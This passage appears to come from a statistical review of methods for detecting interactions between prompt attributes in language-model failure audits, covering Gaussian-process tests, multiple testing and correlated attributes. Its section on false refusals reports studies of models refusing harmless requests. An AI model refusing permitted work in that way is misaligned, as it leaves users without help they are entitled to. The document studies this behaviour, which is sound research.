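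The table doesn't show that restricting the model to pairs caused the gain over the standard GP. When Wiecha and colleagues kept the older test and only switched to a pairwise kernel, power fell from 53.1% to 43.7%. With 300 observations, the same switch raised power from 66.5% to 98.6%, so the restriction helps in some conditions. Much of the rest of the gain comes from how the new test uses δ. In the older test, δ controls both whether x₁ is in the model and how smooth its effect is. Near δ = 0, the effect is smoothed to a straight line. When x₁'s effect was a full cosine wave, which has no overall slope, the older test with a standard kernel had 11.6% power with 100 observations, little better than chance, compared with 62.5% for the new test.

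Bayesian kernel machine regression, a popular method in environmental health, gives each predictor a probability of belonging in the model. With a cut-off of 0.9, it nearly matched the new test in the table and gave far fewer false alarms, but it detected the cosine effect only 29.2% of the time. The auditor also can't directly choose the method's Type I error rate. With a cut-off of 0.5, the false alarm rate was 30.6% in the interaction example and 84.4% in a joint test of five predictors.

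With 100 observations, the test for *any* pairwise interaction had only 47.8% power, compared with 98.5% for the test of the correct pair, because noise in all the irrelevant pairs also affected it. With 300 observations, its power was 98.9%. Its Type I error rate with 100 observations was 12.7%, and the rate for the joint test of five predictors was 15.2%. Over 2,000 repetitions, an exact 10% test should have an error rate between about 8.7% and 11.3%, so these two tests give too many false positives in small samples.

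### From normal outcomes to failure counts

The test assumes normally distributed outcomes, and Wiecha and colleagues leave other kinds to future work. An auditor with enough data for the normal approximation can apply it to the observed logits, using the known noise variance of each. For sparser data, the auditor can use score tests based on the yes/no outcomes. According to Huang and Zhang, these work less well for single yes/no outcomes than for normal ones but improve rapidly as the number of answers per observation grows. A safer option is to simulate the null distribution by generating many sets of failure counts from the fitted null model, refitting the model to each set, and recording how often T is at least as large as the observed value.

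Failure data are also much noisier than the simulated data. For the invented health assistant, differences between the four cells account for about 4% of the variance in single yes/no answers, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.04. Each observation would have to average about 26 answers to reach a ratio of 1. The simulated interaction was also very strong, accounting for 61% of the signal's variance, compared with 2.1% for the health assistant's. To detect the health assistant's interaction with 80% power at the 5% level, an auditor would need about 12,000 answers per cell if the interaction is measured in logits, or 2,400 if it is measured in percentage points. The two figures differ because "no interaction" is a different hypothesis on each scale, so the auditor should choose the scale before looking at the data.

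An interaction test also depends on how well the null model, which contains only main effects, fits those effects. In simulations with samples of 200, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *A Cross-validated Ensemble Approach to Robust Hypothesis Testing of Continuous Nonlinear Interactions*, found that a null model too smooth to follow the true main effects left patterns in the residuals that looked like an interaction. A nominal 5% test then had a false-positive rate as high as 24%. When the null model was too flexible, it absorbed real interactions and the test lost power. They propose combining several kernels, weighted by how well they predict held-out data.

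The worst false-alarm rate came from a squared exponential kernel with an estimated length-scale. Wiecha and colleagues use the same kind of kernel, with one length-scale for all predictors, and they simulated only smooth effects, so an auditor should be cautious if the failure rate jumps once a prompt exceeds a certain length. This is less of a concern for unordered attributes, because each language or request type can have its own main effect.

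All of these simulations also drew the predictors independently. Wiecha and colleagues don't test correlated predictors in the main paper or the supplement, and they note in the supplement that the centring implicitly assumes uncorrelated predictors. Cho and Liu make a similar assumption. The reported error rates therefore apply best to audits in which the auditor balanced the attributes by design.

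### What a significant result leaves open

A significant result for x₁ doesn't show whether its effect is positive or negative, what shape it has, or whether it is a main effect or an interaction. Wiecha and colleagues advise using the test to choose which terms to include in a GAM, then fitting the GAM to plot the effects. The test solves the GAM's main problem, which is deciding which interactions to include, and the GAM predicts better and gives good intervals for each curve.

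One study applied this test to metals in private wells and estimated obesity rates in 1,693 census tracts in North Carolina. Eleven metals were jointly associated with obesity (p = 0.001), but the association was not significant in a linear model (p = 0.717). Individually, only arsenic (p = 0.02) and lead (p = 0.05) showed evidence of an association. There was also evidence of interactions between arsenic and median income (p = 0.035) and between arsenic and lead (p = 0.044).

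The follow-up GAM gave only weak evidence for these interactions, with p-values of 0.088 and 0.241. Its fitted surface showed a stronger association between arsenic and obesity in richer tracts, but no tract had both high arsenic and high income, so part of that surface is extrapolation. Lead was associated with less obesity, contrary to laboratory studies in animals, and the researchers suggest that confounding may explain this. The obesity rates were model estimates based largely on demographics. Wiecha and colleagues present the interactions as candidates for further study, and an auditor should treat a newly found interaction the same way.

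In a second application, to blood samples from 2,507 Americans, the GP test flagged both manganese and its interaction with sex. The GAM then showed little overall association between manganese and a marker of liver injury, but the marker rose with manganese among men, a pattern that a main-effects analysis can miss.

### Planted flaws in clinical prediction models

Researchers can rarely check whether an interaction detected in real data is true. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) avoided this problem by planting flaws themselves. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had an implausible jump in risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited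 each of the 32 models three times. It could only query their predictions and didn't know which models had flaws, although the prompt named the three kinds of problem to report.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script the researchers wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. The study also measured how closely an additive spline model with 42 terms could imitate the audited models. It reproduced 95.9% of the variance in their predictions on average, compared with 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra's descriptions, which had a median of 128 terms. The researchers didn't use the spline model to look for flaws, so the study provides no evidence on how well additive models find them.

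The spline model's high score would not have guaranteed success. Its only two interactions were age with unconsciousness and age with one type of stroke, and none of the eight planted subgroups combined those attributes, so it could have represented the subgroups only by distorting its main effects. It is better to examine what the additive model leaves unexplained. To measure subgroup flaws this way, the researchers fitted main effects to a model's log-odds, added a term for the subgroup, and used that term's coefficient as the measure.

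False alarms were a bigger problem than missed flaws. Of GPT-6 Astra's 1,089 checkable reports, 60% failed the researchers' check. Most of these described something present in the model but smaller than the threshold of 0.25 in log-odds. The audited models always gave the same prediction for the same patient, so there was no sampling noise, and even a tiny measured departure was real. The auditor only had to determine whether it was large enough to matter. For a language model's failure rates, the auditor also has to establish that the departure is real.

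### Testing many pairs

Six attributes form 15 pairs. If there are no interactions and the tests are independent, testing each pair at the 5% level gives at least one false alarm 54% of the time. With ten attributes and 45 pairs, this rises to 90%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, so with 15 pairs each p-value must be below 0.0033. To keep 80% power for one pair, the auditor then needs about 80% more answers. In the well-water study, no individual metal would meet the corrected threshold of 0.0045 for 11 metals. The evidence for the metals as a group is much stronger than for arsenic or lead alone.

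Wiecha and colleagues recommend testing in stages to reduce the number of tests. The auditor first tests natural groups of attributes, then single attributes in the groups that matter, and then interactions among the attributes that remain. *Gene-centric gene-gene interaction* (2012) takes a similar approach in genetics. It first screens pairs of genes for any overall contribution, then tests only the contributing pairs for an interaction. The screening test should include interactions, because in the simulated example, screening with the GAM's main-effect test would have discarded x₁, and with it the only real interaction, about 80% of the time.

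Wiecha and colleagues also suggest testing whether there is any interaction before testing many pairs, but in small samples this can miss a real interaction. In their simulation with 100 observations, the first test would have ended the search more than half the time, although the test of the correct pair almost always detected the interaction.

The best test depends on how concentrated the extra failures are. In the earlier table of five languages and five request types, with 200 answers per cell, suppose one cell's true failure rate is 23% and the rate elsewhere is 10%. If we treat all the logits as equally precise, the overall interaction test detects this about 51% of the time. Testing each of the 25 cells for a departure from the main effects, with a Bonferroni correction, detects it about 62% of the time. If the same total departure were spread over many cells, the overall test would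 do better than the per-cell tests.

Interactions that pass any of these procedures will tend to look larger than they are, because some passed partly by chance. Most of a long list of candidates can also fail to hold in new data. In Liu and Yang's study, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Of the relationships that also held in the original patients' data, 33% held in the later patients.

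Auditors of language models can usually get new data far more easily than medical researchers. They can use one set of prompts to choose promising pairs of attributes and then write new prompts to test only those pairs. If three pairs remain after the first round, each needs a p-value below 0.017 in the second round instead of 0.0033. The new answers also give estimates of the sizes of the interactions that aren't inflated by the selection.

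## What audits of language models find

No published audit appears to fit an additive GP to a language model's failure rate. Evidence on how often prompt attributes interact therefore comes from audits that use GPs with non-additive kernels, audits that use other kinds of additive model, and experiments that vary several attributes at once.

### Gaussian processes in earlier audits

The clearest precedent comes from mortgage lending. Cook and Palmer (2023), in *Understanding Models and Model Bias with Gaussian Processes*, trained a simulated lender on real mortgage applications, leaving out the applicants' race, and then added a surcharge to the interest rates of non-white applicants. They fitted a GP to a sample of the lender's decisions and used it to predict what rate each applicant would have received if only their race had been different. In one version, all non-white applicants paid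 the same surcharge. In another, the surcharge fell as the credit score rose, which is an interaction between race and credit score. The table shows some of the estimates in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point):

| Decisions in the sample | Uniform surcharge (true value 18) | Fall with credit score (true value 10) | Fall with credit score (true value 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 | −3.6 | −8.6 |
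| 200 | 21.8 | 29.5 | 58.4 |
| 500 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 54.9 |

With 100 decisions, the GP estimated the uniform surcharge at only half its true size and got the direction of the interaction wrong. With 500, it estimated the uniform surcharge and the strong interaction well, but estimated the weak interaction at twice its true size. Only about 8% of the applicants were non-white, so even the largest sample contained only about 40 non-white applicants. The simulated lender also had no randomness, so an audit of yes/no failures would need more data.

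Cook and Palmer used a single kernel over all attributes, which does not give separate components. To estimate the effect of one attribute, they fixed its value and averaged the GP's predictions over the applicants. When the attributes are independent, this gives the same main effects as the functional ANOVA, apart from the constant.

Piratla and colleagues also use their GP method for classifiers to choose what to test next. They pick the combination of attributes whose estimated accuracy has the highest variance. This is reasonable with their kernel, but not with a main-effects kernel, which can give an untested combination zero variance.

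*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) aims to audit language models with few queries. The researchers tried using a small neural network, rather than a GP, as a stand-in for the audited model. The network needed around 500 queries to imitate a hate-speech model. With fewer, it often got the direction of a disparity between groups right but its size badly wrong. In the end, they used the network only to help keep the test examples varied.

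### Worse than each attribute alone

*LLM GerryMandering*, by Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, is the most detailed study of additivity in language models. It starts from a rule used in many audits, which report an interaction when the model treats a combination of identities worse than it treats either identity alone.

In their example, a model rates how anxious and how depressed various people are. Compared with a Hindu man, it rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. If the effects simply add, a Muslim woman is 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression, which puts her √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the Hindu man. Because 5 is more than either 3 or 4, the rule wrongly counts this as an interaction.

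We can work out exactly when this happens. Let u and v be the effects of the two identities, written as lists of changes on every scale, with u at least as long as v. If the effects add, the combination lies at u + v, and

|u + v|² − |u|² = |v|² + 2u·v

The rule reports an interaction whenever the right-hand side is positive. If u and v have the same length, this happens when the angle between them is below 120°. At larger angles, the two effects partly cancel, and the rule can miss a real interaction.

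A failure rate is a single number, so two effects on it can only have the same sign or opposite signs. If the effects add exactly, the rule flags every pair of attributes that both raise the failure rate, but no pair where one raises it and the other lowers it. In the invented health assistant, the rule would flag medication questions from second-language writers even if the two attributes did not interact.

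The usual significance test shuffles the identities among the test cases and checks whether the combination stands out more in the real data than in the shuffled data. Shuffling removes the main effects along with any interaction, so the test checks whether identity matters at all and can't separate an interaction from the main effects.

### Testing against an additive prediction

Rahul and colleagues instead fit a linear regression with one coefficient for each value of each attribute and no interactions. For each pair of values, they average the regression's errors over all test cases with that pair. The length of this average is the *additive residual distance*. With two attributes, equal weights and a single outcome, it equals the size of the functional ANOVA interaction, which is 0.75 percentage points for the health assistant.

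To find out how large this distance can get by chance, they use a *Freedman–Lane null*, which removes interactions but keeps main effects:

1. Keep the regression's prediction for each test case, flip the sign of its error at random, and add the two together.
2. Refit the regression to the new data and recompute the distance for every pair.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and put the distances for large and small cells on a common scale.
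4. Record the largest standardised distance in each artificial dataset, and flag a real pair only if it exceeds 95% of these maxima.

The fourth step is meant to keep the chance of any false alarm across all pairs at about 5%. The flips assume that errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, but errors for rare failures are far from symmetric. At a failure rate of 5%, most errors are −0.05 and a few are +0.95. Averaging over a large cell reduces the problem, but for small cells, simulating failure counts, as in the previous section, is safer.

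Rahul and colleagues compared the methods on 150 artificial datasets, each with 738 pairs. They built these from real answers by three language models, keeping the main effects and removing all interactions. They then planted interactions of known size to see how many each method would find:

| Measure | Null | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than each attribute alone | Shuffled identities | 66.1 | 48% |
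| Worse than each attribute alone | Freedman–Lane | 0.03 | 32% |
| Additive residual distance | Freedman–Lane | 0.09 | 84% |

The false flags were due to the null, and most of the missed interactions were due to the measure. The comparison of 84% with 32% somewhat overstates the new measure's advantage, because the planted pattern copied interactions that the same measure had found in real answers. Much of the advantage also comes from combining nine outcomes. When the planted interaction affected only one questionnaire item, the new method found it 53% of the time. An ordinary regression with an interaction term for each item found it 97% of the time, but about half of the regression's flags were false. An auditor who measures only one failure rate mainly needs the additive prediction and the right null.

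### An audit of 738 pairs of identities

Rahul and colleagues then applied the method to real models. They generated 10,000 fictional Indian people, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste. They assigned these attributes independently, except that religion had to fit caste, and described each person in one of 50 everyday scenes, such as waiting for a ferry. Thirteen open models with up to 24 billion parameters, plus DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rated every person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, empathy, anxiety and depression. The researchers tested all 738 pairs of attribute values that at least 50 people shared.

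On the nine questionnaire scales, the additive method flagged an average of 22 pairs as significant in the open models, or 3.0%. The older rule with its shuffled null flagged 52, or 7.1%, and only about nine pairs appeared on both lists. On the individual items, the additive method flagged 7.5%.

Gender identity and sexual orientation interacted most strongly on the scales in every model. Their 12 combinations make up less than 2% of the tested pairs but account for a third of all flags. These flags are partly redundant, because one unusual cell distorts the additive predictions for the other cells in its row and column. The combination "man and queer" was significant in 12 models, but in only 4 of them after the researchers accounted for the interaction between "transgender person" and "queer".

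The interactions were small in practical terms. A typical model gave queer transgender people anxiety scores 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the sum of the two labels' separate effects predicted. In a second sample of 5,000 people, about half of all flagged pairs were significant again. The strongest pairs replicated more often, but their direction often changed when the researchers reworded the prompts. An auditor who used only one wording could conclude that two disadvantages compound when they would appear to cancel under another.

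The main audit found almost no interactions involving caste. No pair that included caste was significant in more than 4 of the 13 models, and 47 combinations of caste and socioeconomic status had too few people to test. In a targeted experiment, the researchers therefore changed the same person's caste from Brahmin to Dalit, their class from rich to poor working class, or both. They compared the resulting interaction with that of two small changes, from adult to senior citizen and from middle class to upper middle class. The caste–class interaction, which the main audit had missed for lack of data, was larger in 12 of the 13 models and about as large as the one between gender identity and orientation.

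The study measured which traits the models attribute to people, not how often the models give wrong or harmful answers. Rating a group as more extraverted does not necessarily harm anyone, and an audit of failures might find different interactions.

### False interactions from rounding and from scenes

The answers in this audit are whole numbers, and rounding can create interactions between identities even when their effects on the model's underlying score are additive. Suppose the underlying score for a person is 2.2 and each of two identities adds 0.2. With either identity alone, the score is 2.4, which still rounds to 2. With both, the score is 2.6, which rounds to 3.

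The additive method flagged at least one pair as interacting in 40% of artificial datasets with rounded answers and no planted interactions. Not counting pairs that rounding had clearly shifted lowered the rate to 20%, while the other published methods tested still had rates of 73% or more. When the answers were equally coarse but their averages did add, the additive method's rate was 4.7%. The extra flags were therefore correct, because rounding had created real interactions in the answers.

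A yes/no failure label is even coarser rounding. If every answer has a hidden severity, equal to a sum of attribute effects plus random noise, and the judge marks a failure above some cut-off, the attributes' effects on the failure rate will generally not add in percentage points. They will add in logits if the noise follows a logistic distribution, which is another argument for fitting the model on the logit scale.

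The scenes influenced the answers more than the identities did, and when the regression left them out, the false-alarm rate reached 23.5% in one model. Adding one effect per scene lowered the rate to between 3.5% and 9.0% in the settings the researchers checked. An audit of failures should include a similar component for the topic or scenario behind each prompt.

### Larger interactions between features of the prompt

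Interactions look more important when the attributes describe the task instead of the person. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, measured how often language models pick stereotyped answers. Their main experiment collected 641,600 answers, but it changed one feature of the prompt at a time, so it can't show any interactions. A smaller experiment with 33,600 prompts can, because it crossed three tasks with two perspectives, two assigned roles and two emotional tones, using 200 statements and seven models. These were the largest components:

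| Component | Share of the variance in single answers |
|---|---|
| Task | 8.7% |
| Task × tone | 4.7% |
| Role | 1.4% |
| Task × role | 1.2% |
| Tone | 1.0% |
| Role × tone | 0.5% |

Interactions account for more than a third of the variance in this list. The interaction between task and tone is almost five times as large as the main effect of tone, so an auditor who averaged over tasks would miss most of the influence of tone. Its share ranged from 1.9% to 11.3% across models. The shares apply to differences in percentage points, and some of the interactions might be smaller in logits. The shares also depend on the tasks and tones the researchers chose.

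In another experiment, Gan and colleagues found interactions that no change of scale can remove. They presented the same 200 statements in four test formats and ranked eight models by how often each chose the stereotyped answer. Of the 28 pairs of models, 9 changed order between formats, and for 5 of these the reversal was clearly larger than sampling error. GPT-5.4 chose stereotyped answers 7 percentage points less often than LLaMA-3 70B when answering questions about a short scenario, but 24 points more often when picking the more natural of two sentences.

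### False refusals

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied refusals of harmless requests, which are closer to failures. They asked 16 small and medium-sized open models to answer as a given kind of person would, judging how offensive or polite a text was, or whether one sentence followed from another. They used 15 descriptions of the person and nine versions of the wording, then fitted a logistic regression with main effects only.

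Judging offensiveness raised the logit of refusal by 4.16 compared with the logic task, and judging politeness raised it by 2.06. Mentioning a Black person raised the logit by 2.62 relative to the baseline description, and mentioning a white person raised it by 2.18, while "man" and "able-bodied person" made almost no difference. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the person and the wording. Qwen2.5-32B never refused, so the exact value of its coefficient, −19.34, depends on the constraints the researchers placed on the regression.

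The regression assumes that these effects add in logits, but the published refusal rates do not fit that assumption. Llama 3 8B refused 1.6% of the time on politeness and 23.5% on offensiveness, a 19-fold increase in the odds of refusal. For Qwen1.5-32B, the rates were 11.9% and 17.3%, a 1.6-fold increase in the odds. The interaction is a crossover, because Llama refused less often than Qwen on politeness but more often on offensiveness.

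The wording shows an even clearer one. A third of the prompts left the form of the answer open, and the rest demanded a bare label. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues give refusal rates for the open prompts and for all prompts together, from which we can calculate the rate for the stricter prompts. For the offensiveness task, the results are:

| Model | Open prompts | Stricter prompts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
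| Llama 2 7B | 61% | 84% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 8% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 52% | about 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40% | about 0% |

Stricter prompts prevented nearly all refusals in two of the models but apparently increased them in both Llama 2 models. The paper concludes that wording has a relatively weak effect, but a regression without interactions can give that impression when strong effects in opposite directions cancel.

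Most of these interactions are between the model and some other attribute, so an auditor of a single model doesn't need to estimate them. But they mean that one model's results don't reliably predict another's. There is also some evidence of an interaction within one model, Qwen1.5-32B. It refused more often on offensiveness than on politeness overall, but reportedly refused more often on politeness for transgender and non-binary people.

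### Prompt length

Only one study examined a continuous attribute, the length of the problem. In *Too long; didn't solve*, Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026) gave 607 new mathematics problems to five models from 2025, five times each. Longer problems tended to have higher failure rates, with a rank correlation of 0.28. When the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's failure rate against the logarithm of the word count, doubling the length went with an average increase of about 8 percentage points.

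The slopes of the five lines vary widely relative to their average of 0.118. Cabrera and colleagues describe the lines as nearly parallel because the variance of the slopes is only 0.006, but that is a standard deviation of 0.077. When length doubles, the increase would average 8 points, with a standard deviation of about 5 points across models. This estimate is very uncertain because there are only five models, but it doesn't support the claim that length affects all models equally.

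Models with higher failure rates on short problems have flatter lines, and the lines converge as problems get longer. This could be because the weaker models already fail so often that their rates have little room to rise. GPT-4.1, for instance, failed 86% of the time overall. In that case, much of the interaction might disappear if failure rates were expressed in logits. The researchers recommend that future work model the failure counts directly, which would help test this.

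These results don't show that length causes failures, since longer problems may simply be harder. The researchers also kept only problems that two strong models had already failed to solve, so the relationship may differ for ordinary questions.

### Experiments with safety failures

Few published experiments vary several prompt attributes in combination and count safety failures. The best example is the test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues. According to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), the advice shifted towards less urgent care when friends or family played down the symptoms, with an odds ratio of 11.7. Race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effects.

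The test could have detected only a very large interaction. The margin of error for the difference between Black and white patients was about 11 percentage points. An interaction compares two such differences, each based on half the data, which doubles the margin to about 22 points. The experiment therefore might not detect a serious disadvantage for Black patients when relatives play down their symptoms.

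*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) counts harmful answers on a larger scale, but it reports them by model and benchmark, and separately by the demographic group that a prompt concerns. Even these tables show an interaction between model and benchmark. Two small models, Airavata-7B and Baichuan2-7B, gave harmful answers at similar rates on one benchmark (11.7% and 13.5%). On another benchmark, made up of prompts about demographic groups, their rates were 4.2% and 0.15%, a 29-fold difference in odds.

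### Few interactions, or too little data?

These results may mean that attributes rarely interact, or that audits are too small to detect most interactions. The audit of 738 pairs supports both explanations. Only 3.0% of the pairs had significant interactions, and those were small, but the audit also missed the interaction between caste and class.

The second problem would be worse in an audit of failures. Suppose an auditor took the same 10,000 people and recorded one pass or fail result for each, with an overall failure rate of 5%. A cell's failure rate would have to differ from the additive prediction by about four standard errors to be significant after correction for 738 tests. That is about 12 percentage points in a cell with 50 people, and 3 points in a cell with 830, the typical size for a combination of gender identity and orientation. An interaction that raised a small group's failure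 rate from 5% to 10% would usually go unnoticed.

In these audits, interactions between two identity attributes seem to be small and uncommon, while interactions that involve the task, the answer format or the model are often large. Wong's medical triage experiment fits this pattern only partly, because the two attributes that interacted, the prompt's language and the patient's country, describe the user as much as the request. The studies also measured different outcomes, from attributed traits to refusals, which could explain some of the difference in interaction size.

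Counting significant pairs is a poor way to settle the question, because the count depends on the amount of data. It would be better to estimate how much the interactions vary overall, including those too small to detect individually. An additive GP does this through the variance of each interaction kernel, and an ordinary random-effects regression can do it too. Rahul and colleagues ran such a regression, known as MAIHDA in social epidemiology, which adds a random effect for each subgroup to an additive model. Of the methods used in these audits, it is the closest to an additive GP, but they used it to flag subgroups. It found the same three strongest interactions in at least 12 of the 13 models. On rounded artificial data without planted interactions, however, it falsely flagged a subgroup in 97% of datasets, partly because it does not correct for the number of subgroups. A GP's intervals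 need the same caution when an auditor searches hundreds of them for the largest effects.

An auditor who can study only a few interactions should probably start with those between request type or answer format and each user attribute, and give each pair its own variance in the kernel. For small groups at high risk, it is safer to write matched prompts that change only the two attributes, as Rahul and colleagues did for caste and class.

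## Correlated attributes

The variances of main effects and interactions add up to the total variance only if the attributes are independent in the reference distribution. An auditor who writes the prompts can make the attributes independent, but in real use they rarely are. Older people ask about different illnesses from younger people, and second-language writers may ask about different things from native speakers.

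Suppose half of the invented health assistant's questions come from second-language writers. Medication makes up 80% of their questions, but only 20% of native speakers' questions. The failure rate in each cell is the same as before:

| Cell | Share of all questions | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, symptoms | 40% | 2% |
| Native speakers, medication | 10% | 10% |
| Second-language writers, symptoms | 10% | 4% |
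| Second-language writers, medication | 40% | 15% |

The overall failure rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6% for native speakers and 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.8% for second-language writers. The gap is 9.2 points, compared with 3.5 points for the same model in a balanced design. Most of the gap arises because second-language writers ask more often about medication, which has a higher failure rate for both groups.

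The opposite mix would reverse the gap. If medication made up 80% of native speakers' questions and 20% of second-language writers' questions, the failure rates would be 8.4% and 6.2%, respectively. Second-language writers would have the lower overall rate even though the model fails them more often on both kinds of question, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

Correlation can cause three problems. Two attributes may share variation that can't be attributed to either alone, an unrecorded attribute may distort the estimated effect of a recorded one, and some combinations of attributes may have too little data. These problems need different remedies, and collecting more answers doesn't solve all of them.

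### Variation that two attributes share

With equal weights on the cells, the effects were ±1.75 points for language, ±4.75 for request type and ±0.75 for their interaction. If we keep these components but use the correlated mix of questions, the variance of the failure rate across questions is

3.06 + 22.56 + 0.36 + 9.98 = 35.96

The first three terms are the variances of language, request type and the interaction. The last is twice the covariance between the two main effects, which is positive because second-language writing and medication usually occur together. This term makes up 28% of the total and cannot be assigned to either attribute alone. The interaction averages +0.45 points instead of zero because the two cells where it is positive now contain 80% of the questions.

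The orthogonal additive kernel of *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* would give these components, because it centres each attribute's effect using only that attribute's frequencies.

The usual way of calculating variance shares counts the shared part twice. Knowing only the language group explains 21.16 of the total variance (59%), and knowing only the request type explains 33.64 (94%), so the shares add up to 152%.

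With little data, the GP's prior also affects how the model divides an effect between correlated attributes. Suppose language has no effect, and the failure rate is 3% for symptom questions and 12.5% for medication questions. An auditor collects 200 answers in the correlated mix and fits main effects in percentage points, with a prior standard deviation of 3 points for each attribute's effect. On average, the fitted model will show a language gap of about 1.4 points. The prior makes two moderate effects more plausible than one large effect, so the model attributes some of the medication effect to language. With 2,000 answers, the false gap shrinks to about 0.3 points. In a balanced design, it would average zero for any number of answers.

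Correlation also makes estimates less precise. In a regression with two attributes whose correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). Here ρ is 0.6, so the auditor needs 56% more answers than in a balanced design for the same precision. If medication made up 95% of one group's questions and 5% of the other's, ρ would be 0.9 and the auditor would need more than five times as many.

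### Attributes that nobody recorded

If the auditor hasn't recorded the request type, the model attributes the whole 9.2-point gap to language. More data would only make the auditor more confident in this answer. With 10,000 questions, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 8.1 to 10.3 points, but the gap is only 3.5 points when the groups ask the same mix of questions.

Reweighting or decomposing the recorded attributes cannot fix this. An auditor can record more attributes, but some differences between groups will always go unrecorded, such as how much relevant detail people include. It is more reliable to take the same question and change only the attribute of interest, which keeps everything else the same, whether or not anyone recorded it.

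Holding more attributes fixed isn't always better. If people write shorter messages because they are using a second language, and the language model fails more often on short messages, then part of the effect of language works through length. An additive model that includes both attributes compares second-language writers with native speakers who write equally short messages. This comparison leaves out the part of the effect that works through length, so the auditor should report whether the audit estimates the full effect of writing in a second language or only the part that remains when length is held fixed.

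### Combinations with little or no data

Strong correlation leaves some cells nearly empty. With the 95% and 5% shares, 1,000 logged questions would include about 25 symptom questions from second-language writers. At a failure rate of 4%, the auditor should expect about one failure among them.

If a cell is empty, the GP predicts its failure rate from the other cells and the prior. We saw earlier that a main-effects model fitted to the other three cells predicts a failure rate of 18.5% for medication questions from second-language writers, when the true rate is 15%. An auditor whose reference distribution weights all four cells equally would put a quarter of the weight on the empty cell and report an average language gap of 5.25 points instead of 3.5.

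Wiecha and colleagues warn that extrapolation can make their tests unreliable and is hard to spot when there are many attributes. Before interpreting any effect, an auditor should list the combinations of attribute values that have substantial weight in the reference distribution but few answers. The auditor can write prompts for combinations that are possible but missing, and should give impossible ones zero weight.

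### Functional ANOVA for dependent attributes

The ordinary functional ANOVA formulas give strange results when we average over correlated data. The average failure rate is 8.2%, and the group averages give effects of ±4.6 points for language and ±5.8 points for request type. The interaction for medication questions from second-language writers is the remainder, 15 − 8.2 − 4.6 − 5.8 = −3.6 points. It is negative even though the model fails on these questions more often than the balanced main effects predict.

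These formulas can produce an interaction term for a function that has no interaction. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) applies them to the function β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are normal variables with correlation ρ. The resulting interaction term is −β₂ρx₁ − β₁ρx₂.

Hooker (2007) proposed a decomposition that accounts for the correlation, because common ways of describing a function can overemphasize combinations that rarely occur. In the example, equal weighting gives half the total weight to two cells that contain only a fifth of the questions.

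Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA uses the actual distribution of the attributes and allows main effects to be correlated. It requires only that each interaction be uncorrelated with every function of some but not all of its attributes, a condition called *hierarchical orthogonality*. The interaction between language and request type must therefore average to zero over the actual questions in each language group and in each request type.

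For attributes with a limited number of values, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, give an explicit formula. With two attributes of two values each, the interaction in a cell is c/w or −c/w, where w is the cell's share of questions and c is a constant. Its sign alternates between neighbouring cells. In the example c is 0.12, so the interaction is 0.12/0.4 = +0.30 points in the two common cells and −0.12/0.1 = −1.20 in the two rare ones. These are the three sets of components:

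| Component (percentage points) | Equal weights | Ordinary formulas, actual questions | Generalized functional ANOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7.75 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Language | ±1.75 | ±4.6 | ±1.75 |
| Request type | ±4.75 | ±5.8 | ±4.75 |
| Interaction: native speakers, symptoms | +0.75 | +4.2 | +0.30 |
| Interaction: native speakers, medication | −0.75 | +0.6 | −1.20 |
| Interaction: second-language writers, symptoms | −0.75 | −3.0 | −1.20 |
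| Interaction: second-language writers, medication | +0.75 | −3.6 | +0.30 |

The main effects match the balanced ones only because this example is symmetrical. In general, with two attributes, the main effects are the coefficients of a regression without an interaction, fitted to the actual mix of questions. The language gap is a weighted average of the 2-point gap for symptoms and the 5-point gap for medication, with more weight on the request type that has more data from both language groups. At the clinic for recent immigrants described earlier, the gap would be 3.58 points.

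In *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011) calculate the main effects by repeated averaging. Their method starts with the raw language effect, subtracts it from the failure rates, and averages the remainder for each request type. It then subtracts the request-type effect and averages again for each language group. In the example, the estimate for second-language writers falls from 4.6 to 2.8 to 2.1 points and approaches 1.75. The method works as long as neither attribute completely determines the other.

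They also define a new sensitivity index, which adds to each main effect's variance its covariance with the other main effect. Language then accounts for 22.4% of the total, request type for 76.6% and the interaction for 1.0%. In one of their tests, with the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ and correlated inputs, estimates of the classical indices added up to 1.7 and those of the new ones to 1.

One of Owen and Prieur's two objections to this approach is that an index can be negative. In the reversed mix, where native speakers ask most of the medication questions, the covariance is negative and language gets −12%. Language would then rank below an attribute that has no effect on the failure rate, whose index would be zero. An auditor can avoid this by listing the covariance separately, as Chastaing and colleagues also suggest. In the original mix, language alone accounts for 8.5% of the variance,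 request type alone for 62.7%, the interaction for 1.0% and the covariance for 27.7%.

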